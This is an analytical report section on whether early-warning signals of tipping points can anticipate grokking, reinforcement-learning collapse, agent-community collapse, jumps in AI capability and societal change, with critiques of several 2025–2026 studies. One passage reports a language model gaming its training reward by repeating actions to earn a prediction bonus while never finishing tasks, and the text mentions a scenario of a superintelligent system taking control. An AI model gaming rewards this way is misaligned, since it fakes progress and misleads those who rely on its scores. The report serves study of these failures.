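The detector recognises danger equally well in all three cases, but its record looks best when its warnings do the most harm. Researchers could test it fairly by sealing their forecasts until the deadline, but the forecasts would help nobody in the meantime. Public forecasts of social change caused by AI would have the same problem. It does not arise with the Neolithic or Pueblo records because nobody issued a warning at the time, but this also means that a success there would not show that a public alarm works.

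### Signs of a wanted change

Some researchers look for the same signals before changes they hope for, and call them early opportunity signals. *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point in the UK's second-hand electric vehicle market* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025) analysed how often visitors to a car-selling website viewed adverts for electric cars rather than other cars. If the dominance of petrol and diesel cars is losing its stability, interest in electric cars should take longer to return to normal after a burst of attention.

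Five such bursts of interest occurred between 2018 and July 2023, two after the government announced dates for ending sales of new petrol cars and three during fuel shortages or price rises. Interest took more than six times as long to fall most of the way back after the June 2022 burst as after the November 2020 burst. Autocorrelation and variance also rose over the whole period. In two price bands between £10,000 and £20,000, the share of views appeared to tip from December 2022.

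But the bursts had different causes. An announcement is news for a few days, while expensive petrol gives people a reason to look at electric cars for as long as the price stays high. Longer returns to normal may therefore reflect longer shocks. Veraart and colleagues, by contrast, could choose the disturbance when they timed the recovery of cyanobacteria.

Boulton and colleagues tested the trends against shuffled data, which is usually too weak a null model. One referee objected to this, and another wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect a switch to electric cars on this evidence. Boulton and colleagues replied that the behaviour they saw was mainly due to cars returning to the market after three-year leases. A larger supply of affordable cars could attract more views without any loss of stability.

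Global Tipping Points (2023), an international review, advises researchers to establish independently that a system can tip before using these signals as a warning. Boulton and colleagues rely on the example of Norway, where electric cars have taken over the market for new cars. They also point to feedbacks that could drive such a change: higher sales make batteries cheaper and encourage investment in charging points. This is better prior evidence than researchers have for most societies, but it does not show how close the British used-car market was to a threshold in 2023.

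Later sales do not show whether electric cars are in the early part of a self-sustaining takeover of the used-car market or are spreading steadily as a cheaper product. Their share of used-car sales rose from 1.7 per cent in 2023 to 2.5 per cent in 2024, according to char.gy's *Second-Hand, In Demand*. In July 2026 Broker News reported growth of 45 per cent over 12 months, followed by 32 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. If total sales stayed about level, the share would still be roughly 5 per cent. A forecast made in 2023 would have been easier to judge if it had named a market share and a year.

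## Neural networks in training and groups of AI agents

Researchers have few comparable cases of past societies that did not change abruptly, but they can produce as many such cases as they want with neural networks. They can train the same small network hundreds of times, changing only its random starting point or a single setting. The runs that never change abruptly serve as controls, like the yeast kept in constant conditions.

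### Grokking

A neural network computes its answers using adjustable numbers called weights. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, calculates how every weight affects the error on them (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Researchers keep some examples out of training to test whether the network has learnt the rule or only memorised the training examples.

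In grokking, a network's accuracy on new examples rises suddenly, long after it has memorised its training examples. Researchers first reported this in 2022 in networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (modulo 97, 96 + 3 = 2). These networks memorise their training examples within hundreds of steps, but may need thousands more before they can solve examples they haven't seen.

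Training accuracy cannot be used to predict the jump because it is already at 100 per cent, both in networks that will generalise in 1,000 steps and in those that never will. Most of these experiments use strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Without it, the same networks usually memorise the training data without generalising, so they can serve as controls.

### A jump without a bifurcation

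A sudden jump in training may look like a tipping point, but a very simple network can jump without one. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by ab, when the right answer is to multiply by s. If the error is ½(s − ab)², training changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Weights that start equal stay equal, and the strength of the skill, u = ab, then follows

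du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While both weights are tiny, changing one of them hardly affects the answer, so learning is slow. The table gives the times for s = 1.

| Starting strength, u | Time to reach 10% of full strength | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| One millionth | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| One trillionth | 12.7 | 2.2 |

A smaller initial u makes the plateau longer but leaves the jump equally fast. No outside condition changes during the plateau. The network starts close to u = 0, which is unstable from the beginning, like a marble placed almost exactly on top of a ridge. The state u = s is stable throughout, with a constant recovery rate of 2s. Because no stable state loses its stability, the theory gives no reason to expect critical slowing down.

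Variance across runs could still rise before the jump, even though nothing is recovering more slowly, because runs with slightly different starting points move apart exponentially during the plateau. A better signal is u itself, whose logarithm rises almost linearly from the start. Anyone who could measure u could predict when the jump would happen while the network's answers were still useless.

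This is not a model of grokking, because its training error falls at the same time as the skill appears. In a larger network, slowly changing weights might act as a drifting condition for faster ones, and a bifurcation could then occur. But researchers would have to show that the weights behave this way in a given network before treating a rise in variance as a sign of a bifurcation.

### Whether the order of two training steps matters

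Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a signal called the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the current weights, take a step on batch A and then one on batch B. Go back to the starting weights and take the two steps in the opposite order. The defect is

(distance between the two end points) / (length of first step on A × length of first step on B)

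For example, suppose a single weight θ starts at 0. Batch A pulls it towards 1 with a gradient of θ − 1, and batch B pulls it towards −1 with a gradient of 3(θ + 1). With a step size of 0.1, A then B leads to −0.23, while B then A leads to −0.17. The end points are 0.06 apart and the first steps have lengths 0.1 and 0.3, so the defect is 0.06/(0.1 × 0.3) = 2. The defect reflects the curvature of the error, because if the gradients did not change as the weight moved, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero.

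Xu measured it every 100 to 500 steps, taking the median of five pairs of batches. The alarm goes off when this median exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements.

The networks were trained on two tasks. In SCAN, they turned commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, which had only 50 training examples, they predicted how deeply nested each position was in a string of brackets. Xu counted a network as having grokked once its accuracy on new examples was at least 98 per cent on three checks in a row.

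Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 grokked. The alarm came before the jump in 11 of them and never went off in the other. Of 16 Dyck runs, 15 grokked, all after an alarm according to the table of individual runs, although the text sometimes gives 14. The lead ranged from 200 to 112,000 steps and depends heavily on how the jump is defined. For three Dyck runs, Xu also dated grokking from the first check at 95 per cent, which reduced the average lead from about 4,700 steps to 800.

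### A lead-time law that cannot give a date

Xu fitted a power law to the lead times. For SCAN, where T is the step at which the network groks, it is

lead = 0.149 × T^1.18

The exponent is 1.13 for Dyck, and Xu had earlier found 1.27 for modular arithmetic. A third exponent is also above 1, and Xu concludes from all three that slower runs give proportionally more warning.

The fit is close mostly because the lead is calculated as T minus the step of the alarm, and the alarm usually comes early. If the alarm always came at step 1,000, the lead would be 1,000 steps when T is 2,000 and 99,000 when T is 100,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.17, even though the alarm in this example contains no information about T. The fitted law also fails for slow runs. For the SCAN run that grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm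 before the start of training.

Knowing when an alarm went off does little to help someone watching a run predict when grokking will happen. In different Dyck runs, an alarm at step 1,000 was followed by grokking at step 1,200, 10,800 or 44,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, explains some of this spread.

### Interfering with the signal

Xu also tried to change the outcome. One treatment removed the part of each gradient that pointed outside the few directions in which the weights had mainly been moving. This delayed grokking in Dyck from about step 2,900 to 4,500. In SCAN, grokking occurred at about step 28,500 instead of between steps 9,500 and 17,500. In modular arithmetic, the treatment prevented grokking.

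Treatments meant to increase the defect had mixed results. A single large push brought grokking forward to about step 1,500 in Dyck, had no effect in modular arithmetic, and stopped the SCAN network from grokking within the time allowed. Repeated noise brought grokking forward to about step 8,500 in SCAN. Xu calls this 32 per cent faster than the fastest untreated run, but that run grokked at step 9,500, so the reduction is only 11 per cent.

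The delays show that the networks need to move in the blocked directions. They are weaker evidence about the defect itself, since blocking most of a network's possible directions would probably slow many kinds of learning. The push in SCAN also suggests that raising the defect does not necessarily lead to grokking.

### Runs that never generalised

Xu trained six networks without weight decay as controls and reports "0 false positives", meaning that none of the six grokked, but does not report how often the defect alarm went off in them. In the earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never generalised, well above the tenfold rise the rule requires. The two runs in the main experiments that kept weight decay and still failed to grok would be the most useful controls, but the tables leave them out.

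Memorising alone might set off the alarm, because gradients shrink as a network fits its training examples, and smaller gradients can raise the defect. For small steps, the distance between the end points shrinks in proportion to the gradients, while the product of the step lengths shrinks with their square. If both gradients in the one-weight example became ten times smaller and the curvature stayed the same, the defect would rise from 2 to 20. It may not rise if the curvature also shrinks, and the controls could show whether that happens.

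The test was also easy to pass, because 27 of the 29 runs grokked. An alarm that went off at the first step of every run would have been right 93 per cent of the time and given more warning.

Another of Xu's measurements separates the groups better. Before grokking in Dyck, the gap between the two end points was two to three times as large along the directions the network was using to learn as along random directions. Without weight decay, this ratio stayed near 1. But Xu calculated it for phases such as "pre-grok", which nobody can identify until the run has grokked.

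More control runs would take little computing time, since Xu puts the whole study at about 24 hours on one Apple computer. If the alarm did not go off in any of 30 runs that never grokked, the false-positive rate would probably be below 10 per cent. Some of those runs should keep weight decay and fail to grok for another reason, such as too few training examples, so that the alarm cannot succeed just by detecting weight decay.

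### Signals that lead and signals that arrive with the jump

In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) measured how the network arranges new examples internally, just before it produces an answer. The signal is the distance between groups of examples with different answers, divided by the scatter within each group. The alarm goes off when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In all eight runs of a multiplication task, the alarm went off before grokking, by an average of 950 steps. Because all eight runs grokked, they can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate.

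Two other signals did worse in the same runs. The overall size of the weights fell below its alarm level an average of 450 steps after grokking. A running average of the gradients gave an alarm before grokking in three runs and after it in five. But a signal's timing can depend on the task. In a harder task with permutations, the size of the weights gave an alarm 12,600 steps before grokking.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how evenly the network's internal activity spreads over the available directions. The measure is 1 when the variation is equal in all directions and 0 when it lies in only one. In all ten runs, it fell below about 0.61 before the network grokked, by an average of 1,020 steps. For a layer with 128 units, 0.61 is equivalent to an even spread over about 19 directions.

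Keeping the activity spread out delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, which supports a causal role for the fall in the measure. However, the measure also fell in simpler networks that did not grok, so an alarm based on it would have given false positives there. Truong and colleagues describe the fall as necessary but not sufficient. The threshold also changes with the task, so setting it for a new task would require some completed runs.

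In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Ping Wang (2026) takes the largest tenth of the components of a gradient and lets each pass part of its value to its neighbours in an artificial network, which can set off an avalanche. The largest avalanche grows as N^D, where N is the number of weights and D is the cascade dimension. In modular addition, D fell from about 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after it, crossing 1 as the networks grokked. D stayed above 1 in networks that never grokked.

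The two groups began to diverge 100 to 200 epochs before the jump (an epoch is one pass through the training data). This is promising, but D compares networks of several sizes, so nobody could calculate it from a single run. Ping Wang also lined the runs up by when each one grokked, which is known only afterwards. Without that alignment, D did not clearly cross 1 in the grokking runs. The direction of the crossing also depends on the task, since D rose through 1 in a small logic problem.

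| Signal | Timing in runs that grokked | Runs that did not grok |
|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect (Xu) | Before 26 of 27 jumps | Alarm rate not reported |
| Separation of answers (Golwala) | Before 8 of 8 | None among the eight |
| Spread of activity (Truong and colleagues) | Before 10 of 10 | Also fell in some |
| Size of weights (Golwala) | After 8 of 8 in multiplication | None among the eight |
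| Cascade dimension (Ping Wang) | Crossed 1 at the jump | Stayed above 1 |

Each of these signals depends on an idea about what changes inside a network when it starts to generalise, not on a rise in variance or autocorrelation over time, so its role is more like that of u in the two-weight network. This is a good reason to expect these signals to work better on grokking than a general warning signal would. For the same reason, their success does not support using critical slowing down elsewhere, and they may be useless for other kinds of jump.

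### A language model that becomes predictable and fails

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned more reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Yu Wang (2026) trained language models to do household tasks in a text game. The models earned a reward for finishing a task and a small bonus for predicting what they would see next.

The training method scores each attempt at a task by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts all fail but receive bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, their scores are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Bonuses one-tenth as large would give the same scores, so even a small bonus controls the training when every attempt fails.

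The easiest way for a model to predict the next observation is to repeat the same action. As it does this, it succeeds less often, more groups of attempts contain only failures, and the prediction bonus has more influence on training. Eventually the model predicts perfectly but never finishes a task. One collapsed model gave invalid commands 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 17.3 per cent for a healthy model, so it would have scored better on a check for invalid commands.

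Yu Wang built an alarm from three conditions: the model's choices have become less varied at some point, its predictions are at least 95 per cent accurate, and its attempts last at least 95 per cent of the time allowed. Wang used four collapses to set the thresholds, then applied the rule once, unchanged, to 14 other runs. In the three that collapsed, each 150 steps long, the alarm went off 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse. It also went off in one of the 11 runs that did not collapse, and the model in that run later scored below the usual level.

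This test is fairer than most in the field because the rule was fixed before its evaluation and the test included healthy runs, but it is small. Two of the healthy runs had helped shape the rule, and excluding them leaves one false alarm in nine healthy runs. That is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from under 1 to 48 per cent, and detecting all three collapses is compatible with a detection rate as low as 29 per cent. Five more collapses and two more healthy runs finished after the evaluation, but Yu Wang never scored them. Scoring them would raise the number of collapses in the test from three to eight.

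The 13-step warning may also have come too late. Yu Wang measured the lead time to the point where success stayed near zero, but performance had begun to fall before then. In two of the calibration runs, the decline started about 17 and 40 steps before success reached zero. Once the decline had started, none of the treatments tried restored a model's performance.

The generic part of the rule, less varied choices, did poorly by itself because it also appeared in three runs that did not collapse, including one whose success rate was about to jump from 28 to 59 per cent. The full rule is more specific, but it covers only one kind of collapse. Two runs of larger models with a different training signal collapsed without their attempts reaching the time limit, so they would not have met the third condition.

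This collapse resembles a tipping point more than grokking does, since it involves a feedback loop and persists after its cause is removed. When Yu Wang removed the division by the standard deviation from a collapsed model's training, the success rate stayed at zero for another 50 steps. However, a model that fails every attempt gets almost no information about how to succeed, so it may stay collapsed because nothing pushes it out, rather than because a stable state pulls it back.

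### Autocorrelation in communities of agents

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured autocorrelation in simulated communities where a language model controls each agent. Every day the agents choose a factory to work in, share its output and exchange messages. They can also give resources away or attack one another. Agents that run out of resources disappear from the community, and others can add new members.

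The team told half of the agents to reject a particular value, such as benevolence. They used many runs to estimate how the population tends to change at each size. This gave a stable population size and a lower, unstable size below which the community tends to collapse. They then calculated lag-1 autocorrelation in runs where the community did not collapse. The last column of the table expresses it as the time a small disturbance would take to shrink to 37 per cent of its original size.

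| Value that half the agents reject | Distance between stable and unstable population | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 | 142 days |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 days |
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 days |

Recovery is slower the closer the two populations are, as critical slowing down predicts. Four conditions would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. But some of the differences are small. Even with 5,320 pairs of measurements per condition, the difference between rejecting power and rejecting nothing is only about 1.3 standard errors, by the formula used earlier in the report.

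A drift in the population could also produce the pattern. The communities started with between 3 and 33 agents, and Zhang and colleagues measured deviations from the average population. A community that was still growing slowly towards its stable size would therefore have a high autocorrelation even if it recovered quickly from disturbances. The distance between the two populations comes from the same simulations, so it is not an independent check.

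The comparison shows that more fragile communities can have higher autocorrelation, much as yeast did at fixed dilution factors. It does not test autocorrelation as a warning signal, because no community moved towards its threshold during the study, so it gives no lead time or false-alarm rate. A direct test would slowly raise the share of agents that reject benevolence in some communities and hold it constant in others. The final population changed abruptly at intermediate shares, so such an experiment might produce real transitions.

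The source of the stress would also matter. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, studied single agents on long tasks and compared the agent's apparent picture of its situation with the true one. When they added stress to a puzzle, the amount of stress predicted almost perfectly which runs would collapse (AUC 0.979). Pressure that arose naturally in a simulated shop predicted later failures only modestly. A warning signal that works when researchers apply the stress may therefore do much worse on agents in ordinary use.

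## Whether the signals could warn of jumps in AI capability or its effects on society

Researchers can train a small network hundreds of times, but they can observe only one history of AI progress as a whole. People use "jump" to describe at least three kinds of event. The score on one test can rise suddenly from near zero to near the maximum. The trend across many tests can become steeper. Research or society can also enter a state in which each change speeds up the next. Only this self-reinforcing change resembles a tipping point, so theory might predict critical slowing down only before this kind of jump.

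### Leaps in a test score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so an AI model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026) reports that the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent when the test launched in March 2026. The blogger ddxgz gives 0.43 per cent for a model released that April, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives 7.8 per cent for its successor. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 per cent. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. All these scores come from the standard test setup.

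The same models rose more steadily on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The table's first three index values come from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, and the last two come from the group's November 2026 reports.

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score | Log-odds of the score | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.50% | −5.3 | 155 |
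| GPT-5.5 | April | 0.43% | −5.4 | 159 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | −2.5 | 161 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 0.5 | 169 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 0.9 | about 174 |

Pass-or-fail scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump. If a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish about 1 per cent of such tasks. At 90 per cent per step it finishes 12 per cent, at 95 per cent it finishes 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent it finishes 82 per cent.

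In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones had. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored, because the same models improved smoothly on measures that gave partial credit. More recent work estimates the underlying ability directly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for its mathematics index, using a model in which each question has its own difficulty and the chance of a right answer follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. The log-odds column in the table is a crude version of this correction. On that scale, the rise from 0.43 to 7.8 per cent is as large as the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

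ARC-AGI-3 also exaggerates differences by squaring its efficiency scores. Under the scoring described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a model that takes 100 actions on a level that a person completes in 10 earns (10/100)², or 1 per cent, while a model that takes 13 actions earns 59 per cent. This rule probably explains little of the leap, because ARC Prize found a "binary-like pattern" in which a model that has worked out a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems to have worked out the rules of many more games than earlier models did, which is a real change in what it can do.

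Scores also depend on the test setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves, and between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

Rising variance would be a poor warning of such a leap. On a test of 50 pass-or-fail tasks, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points when the true success rate is 1 per cent, and 7.1 points when it is 50 per cent. The variance therefore grows 25-fold between those two rates, even without any slowing down. Partial credit would be more informative, as the strength of the hidden skill was in the two-weight network.

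### A steeper trend

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. Two separate straight lines fit three of the measures best, with the line for reasoning models starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit each of these three almost as well, so the data do not establish that the change was sudden. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

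A search for early-warning signals before this break would have had almost no data. Only five record-setting models on the index came out before the first reasoning model, and the first two were almost a year apart. A new way of training and running models also probably caused the break, and there is no obvious reason why its arrival should have weakened any existing stable state.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it represents. It counts jumps of more than about ten years as large and finds them rare in the history of technology. A straight line through the scores of the 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 reaches about 168 in early November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, about five months ahead of the line. Later releases will show whether this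 began a steeper trend.

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a detector for growth whose acceleration is increasing. Such growth must have a positive third derivative, but ordinary exponential growth has one too, so the detector combines several features of the curve to tell them apart. On simulated data, it caught 85 to 95 per cent of true cases and gave false alarms in 5 to 15 per cent of the others, depending on the noise. At the highest noise level, an alarm would raise a prior probability of 10 per cent to 39 per cent. Orban did not test the detector on real capability data, and designed it to recognise acceleration that has already begun rather than to warn of it beforehand.

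### The four conditions applied to capability data

The theory applies only to systems that return to a stable state after a disturbance. AI capability has no obvious state of this kind. A company that finds a better training method keeps using it, and its rivals often adopt something similar. The gain does not fade, so there is no recovery whose speed could be measured. A series of record scores cannot fall, because it leaves out every model that does worse than its predecessors.

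Researchers could instead look at deviations from the trend, but these are too small to measure well. The 13 record-setting scores typically lie about 1.2 points from a straight line. Epoch AI's margins of error imply a standard error of about 1.4 points for a single score, so measurement error could explain all of these deviations. The margins are also wider for recent models than for most earlier ones, which could make variance rise even if the true deviations did not grow.

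There are also far too few scores to detect a rise in autocorrelation. With six scores in each of two windows, a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 would be only 0.8 standard errors, by the sample-size formula used earlier. Epoch AI lists many more models, but they include small and cheap ones, so their scores are not a record of one system over time.

The uneven timing of releases adds a false signal. The average gap between record-setting releases fell from 65 days in the first half of the series to 41 in the second. Even if deviations from the trend always shrank to 37 per cent of their size in 60 days, this change in spacing would raise the lag-1 autocorrelation from about 0.34 to 0.51. Thinning layers in an ice core have the same effect.

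Replacing the tests causes a similar problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI models reach top scores within months on tests meant to last for years. Researchers then switch to harder tests and have to join the old and new scales with a statistical model. A change in how well the scales are joined can look like a change in the system being measured.

Capability data also violate the theory's assumptions that shocks are small and independent and that underlying conditions change slowly and consistently. A new training method is a large and lasting shock. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that computing power for training grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. If progress took six months to recover from a disturbance, computing power would at least double in that time. A fall in investment or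 a new law could also reverse the trend.

### Research that speeds itself up

For slowing down to appear, something would have to hold progress at a steady speed and pull it back after a surprise. A shortage of computing power or of researchers' time might do this. A simple invented model shows what would follow. Let v be the speed of progress, h the speed that people could sustain alone, and rv the extra speed that AI contributes to research. If laboratories take a time T to adjust,

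dv/dt = (h + rv − v)/T

The steady speed is h/(1 − r), and the recovery rate is (1 − r)/T. As AI contributes more, the steady speed rises and the recovery rate falls. At r = 1 there is no steady speed, and progress keeps accelerating. The table assumes h = 1, constant noise and one measurement in each period of length T.

| Feedback from AI, r | Speed of progress | Variance of the speed | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
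|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1× | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2× | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5× | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10× | 0.90 |

Critical slowing down occurs in this model, but it is of little use as a warning because the speed of progress rises by the same factor as the variance and is much easier to measure. The beehive model had the same weakness.

Some feedback of this kind may already exist. Globaia reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that progress at one laboratory had about doubled. If feedback alone had caused the doubling, r would have risen from 0 to 0.5. Detecting the matching rise in autocorrelation at two standard errors would take about 105 measurements in each of two windows. With an adjustment time of three months, each window would last 26 years. Estimating r directly would be more practical, for instance by comparing how fast similar research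 teams work with and without AI.

The model also assumes that the feedback can reach r = 1. AI Impacts objects that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and strong enough to dominate. The variance of past scores cannot settle this disagreement.

### Queues, corrections and markets

Some quantities in society fit the theory better because people or institutions work to keep them near a certain level. The argument for watching these quantities is theoretical, and no successful test supports it.

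A queue is the clearest example. If an office can process 100 cases a day and its backlog suddenly grows by 300, the time it needs to catch up depends on its spare capacity.

| New cases per day | Spare capacity per day | Days to clear the burst |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 6 |
| 80 | 20 | 15 |
| 95 | 5 | 60 |
| 99 | 1 | 300 |

AI could push such queues towards their limit by making it easy to produce applications, complaints or bug reports. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and signs that AI was finding vulnerabilities in large numbers. The programmers who have to fix them face such a queue.

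But the office manager can compare arrivals with capacity directly, without studying fluctuations. An overloaded queue also clears if arrivals fall below capacity again, so it is not necessarily a tipping point. It could become one if delays created more work, for example because people who had waited too long applied again. The backlog might then sustain itself after the original rise in arrivals had passed.

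Another possible signal is the time people take to correct errors. If AI produces more false reports while the number of fact-checkers stays the same, each report may circulate for longer. But some errors are harder to check than others, so a longer correction time may reflect better forgeries instead of weaker institutions. The study of interest in electric cars had the same problem. An organisation could avoid this problem by planting harmless, standard errors in its own internal documents at random times and measuring how long its staff take to find them.

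Financial markets offer the most frequent data. Researchers could measure how quickly the gap between buying and selling prices returns to normal after a shock, and whether the recovery slows as automated trading spreads. Autocorrelation was a poor warning sign of past crashes, which is a reason to expect little from this test.

Social data have one advantage over data from the Atlantic because many courts, hospitals and companies adopt AI at different times, so the late adopters can serve as controls. This works only if AI does not affect the late adopters before they adopt it, and if change is slow enough for institutions to respond. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that artificial general intelligence would shorten timescales and remove the margin of error that has allowed inconsistent forms of government to survive. If so, rate-induced tipping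 may be the closer comparison, and its warning signals can come late.

### Proposals to monitor society for warnings

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a reason to look for such signals. It proposes that smaller harms from AI could accumulate and interact until an ordinary shock causes a collapse. Many discussions of AI catastrophe instead assume a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In the paper's imagined scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment have already weakened society when a cyberattack cuts power on three continents.

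This resembles the hollow getting shallower while the marble stays in place, so a loss of resilience might be detectable. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole financial system. But she leaves open which warning signals to use, and suggests simulations as a next step.

Kolt and colleagues compare the sudden appearance of new AI abilities to water freezing, and want regulators to watch for abrupt changes. They do not propose variance, autocorrelation or any other specific statistic. They mainly argue that by the time the evidence is complete, it may be too late to act effectively. Neither paper tests a warning signal on data. The comparison with freezing water cannot replace such a test, because two sudden changes can have different precursors.

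### Whether a discontinuous collapse can give a warning

*Entropy Collapse* (Truong and Truong, 2025) argues that early-warning signals cannot work for a large class of systems, including AI models that train on their own output. Such a model's output can lose variety as common words replace rare ones. Truong and Truong describe this collapse as discontinuous and conclude that variance and autocorrelation give no warning of it. They accept that the signals work before a fold, which they class as continuous.

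Slowing can also precede a discontinuous change, such as a fold. The simulated grazed population and the laboratory yeast both recovered more slowly from disturbances before collapsing abruptly at a fold. Slowing depends on whether the current state loses stability gradually, whatever the size of the jump that follows.

Truong and Truong's own equations also predict slowing down. If P(s) is the probability that the model produces word s, and there are N words, then after each round of training

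new P(s) = (1 − β) × P(s)^α / (sum of P^α over all words) + β/N

α is the strength of the feedback that favours common words, and β is the share of varied data from outside. If all words start equally likely and one becomes slightly more common, a fraction α(1 − β) of that deviation remains after one round. The collapse threshold is where this fraction reaches 1.

The fraction of a deviation that remains after each round is therefore also the ratio of α to its threshold value. It is 50 per cent when α is halfway to the threshold and 97 per cent when α is at 97 per cent of the threshold. With small random disturbances, the lag-1 autocorrelation equals this fraction. The variance is proportional to 1/(1 − fraction²), so it grows about 13-fold between those two points. Entropy, the measure of variety that Truong and Truong follow, responds only to the square of a small deviation, so it is less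 sensitive, but its fluctuations also slow down and grow as α approaches the threshold.

They are right that a warning could fail in practice. In their experiments with a small language model, the varied and collapsed states could both exist once the system reached 97 per cent of the threshold, so a large disturbance might cause a collapse before the threshold itself. Some systems may also start beyond the threshold. The strength of the feedback depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words. At commonly used temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9, their formula mostly puts the model past the threshold from the first round. The system then never approaches the threshold, so no signal has time to develop, whether or not the collapse is discontinuous.

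A direct test would take little compute. Researchers could hold small models at several temperatures on the safe side of the threshold, make one word slightly more common, and count how many rounds the deviation takes to fade.

### The cost of a wrong answer

The best case for trying comes from Kolt and colleagues, who argue that when harm spreads through connected systems, delay can multiply it, while the cost of early precautions often grows only in proportion to how long they last. If the number of systems affected by a fault doubles each month, waiting three months for better evidence means dealing with eight times as many. A weak alarm could therefore justify a cheap, reversible step, such as adding staff to handle an overloaded queue. Many offices already record waiting times, so a trial would cost little. Researchers would need to fix the alarm threshold and deadline in advance, and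 include offices that are not under pressure.

An alarm this unreliable could not justify expensive action against a rare event. Regulators who restricted useful systems because of it would usually be wrong, and people might later ignore a better warning.

For AI capability, false reassurance is the greater danger. The theory predicts no critical slowing down before a new training method produces a leap, and none when no leap is coming. If the signal is equally likely to be absent in both cases, its absence leaves a 10 per cent risk of a leap at 10 per cent and gives a company no reason to drop its precautions. In April 2026 the newest models still scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, no better than the best model when the benchmark launched. Less than five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.
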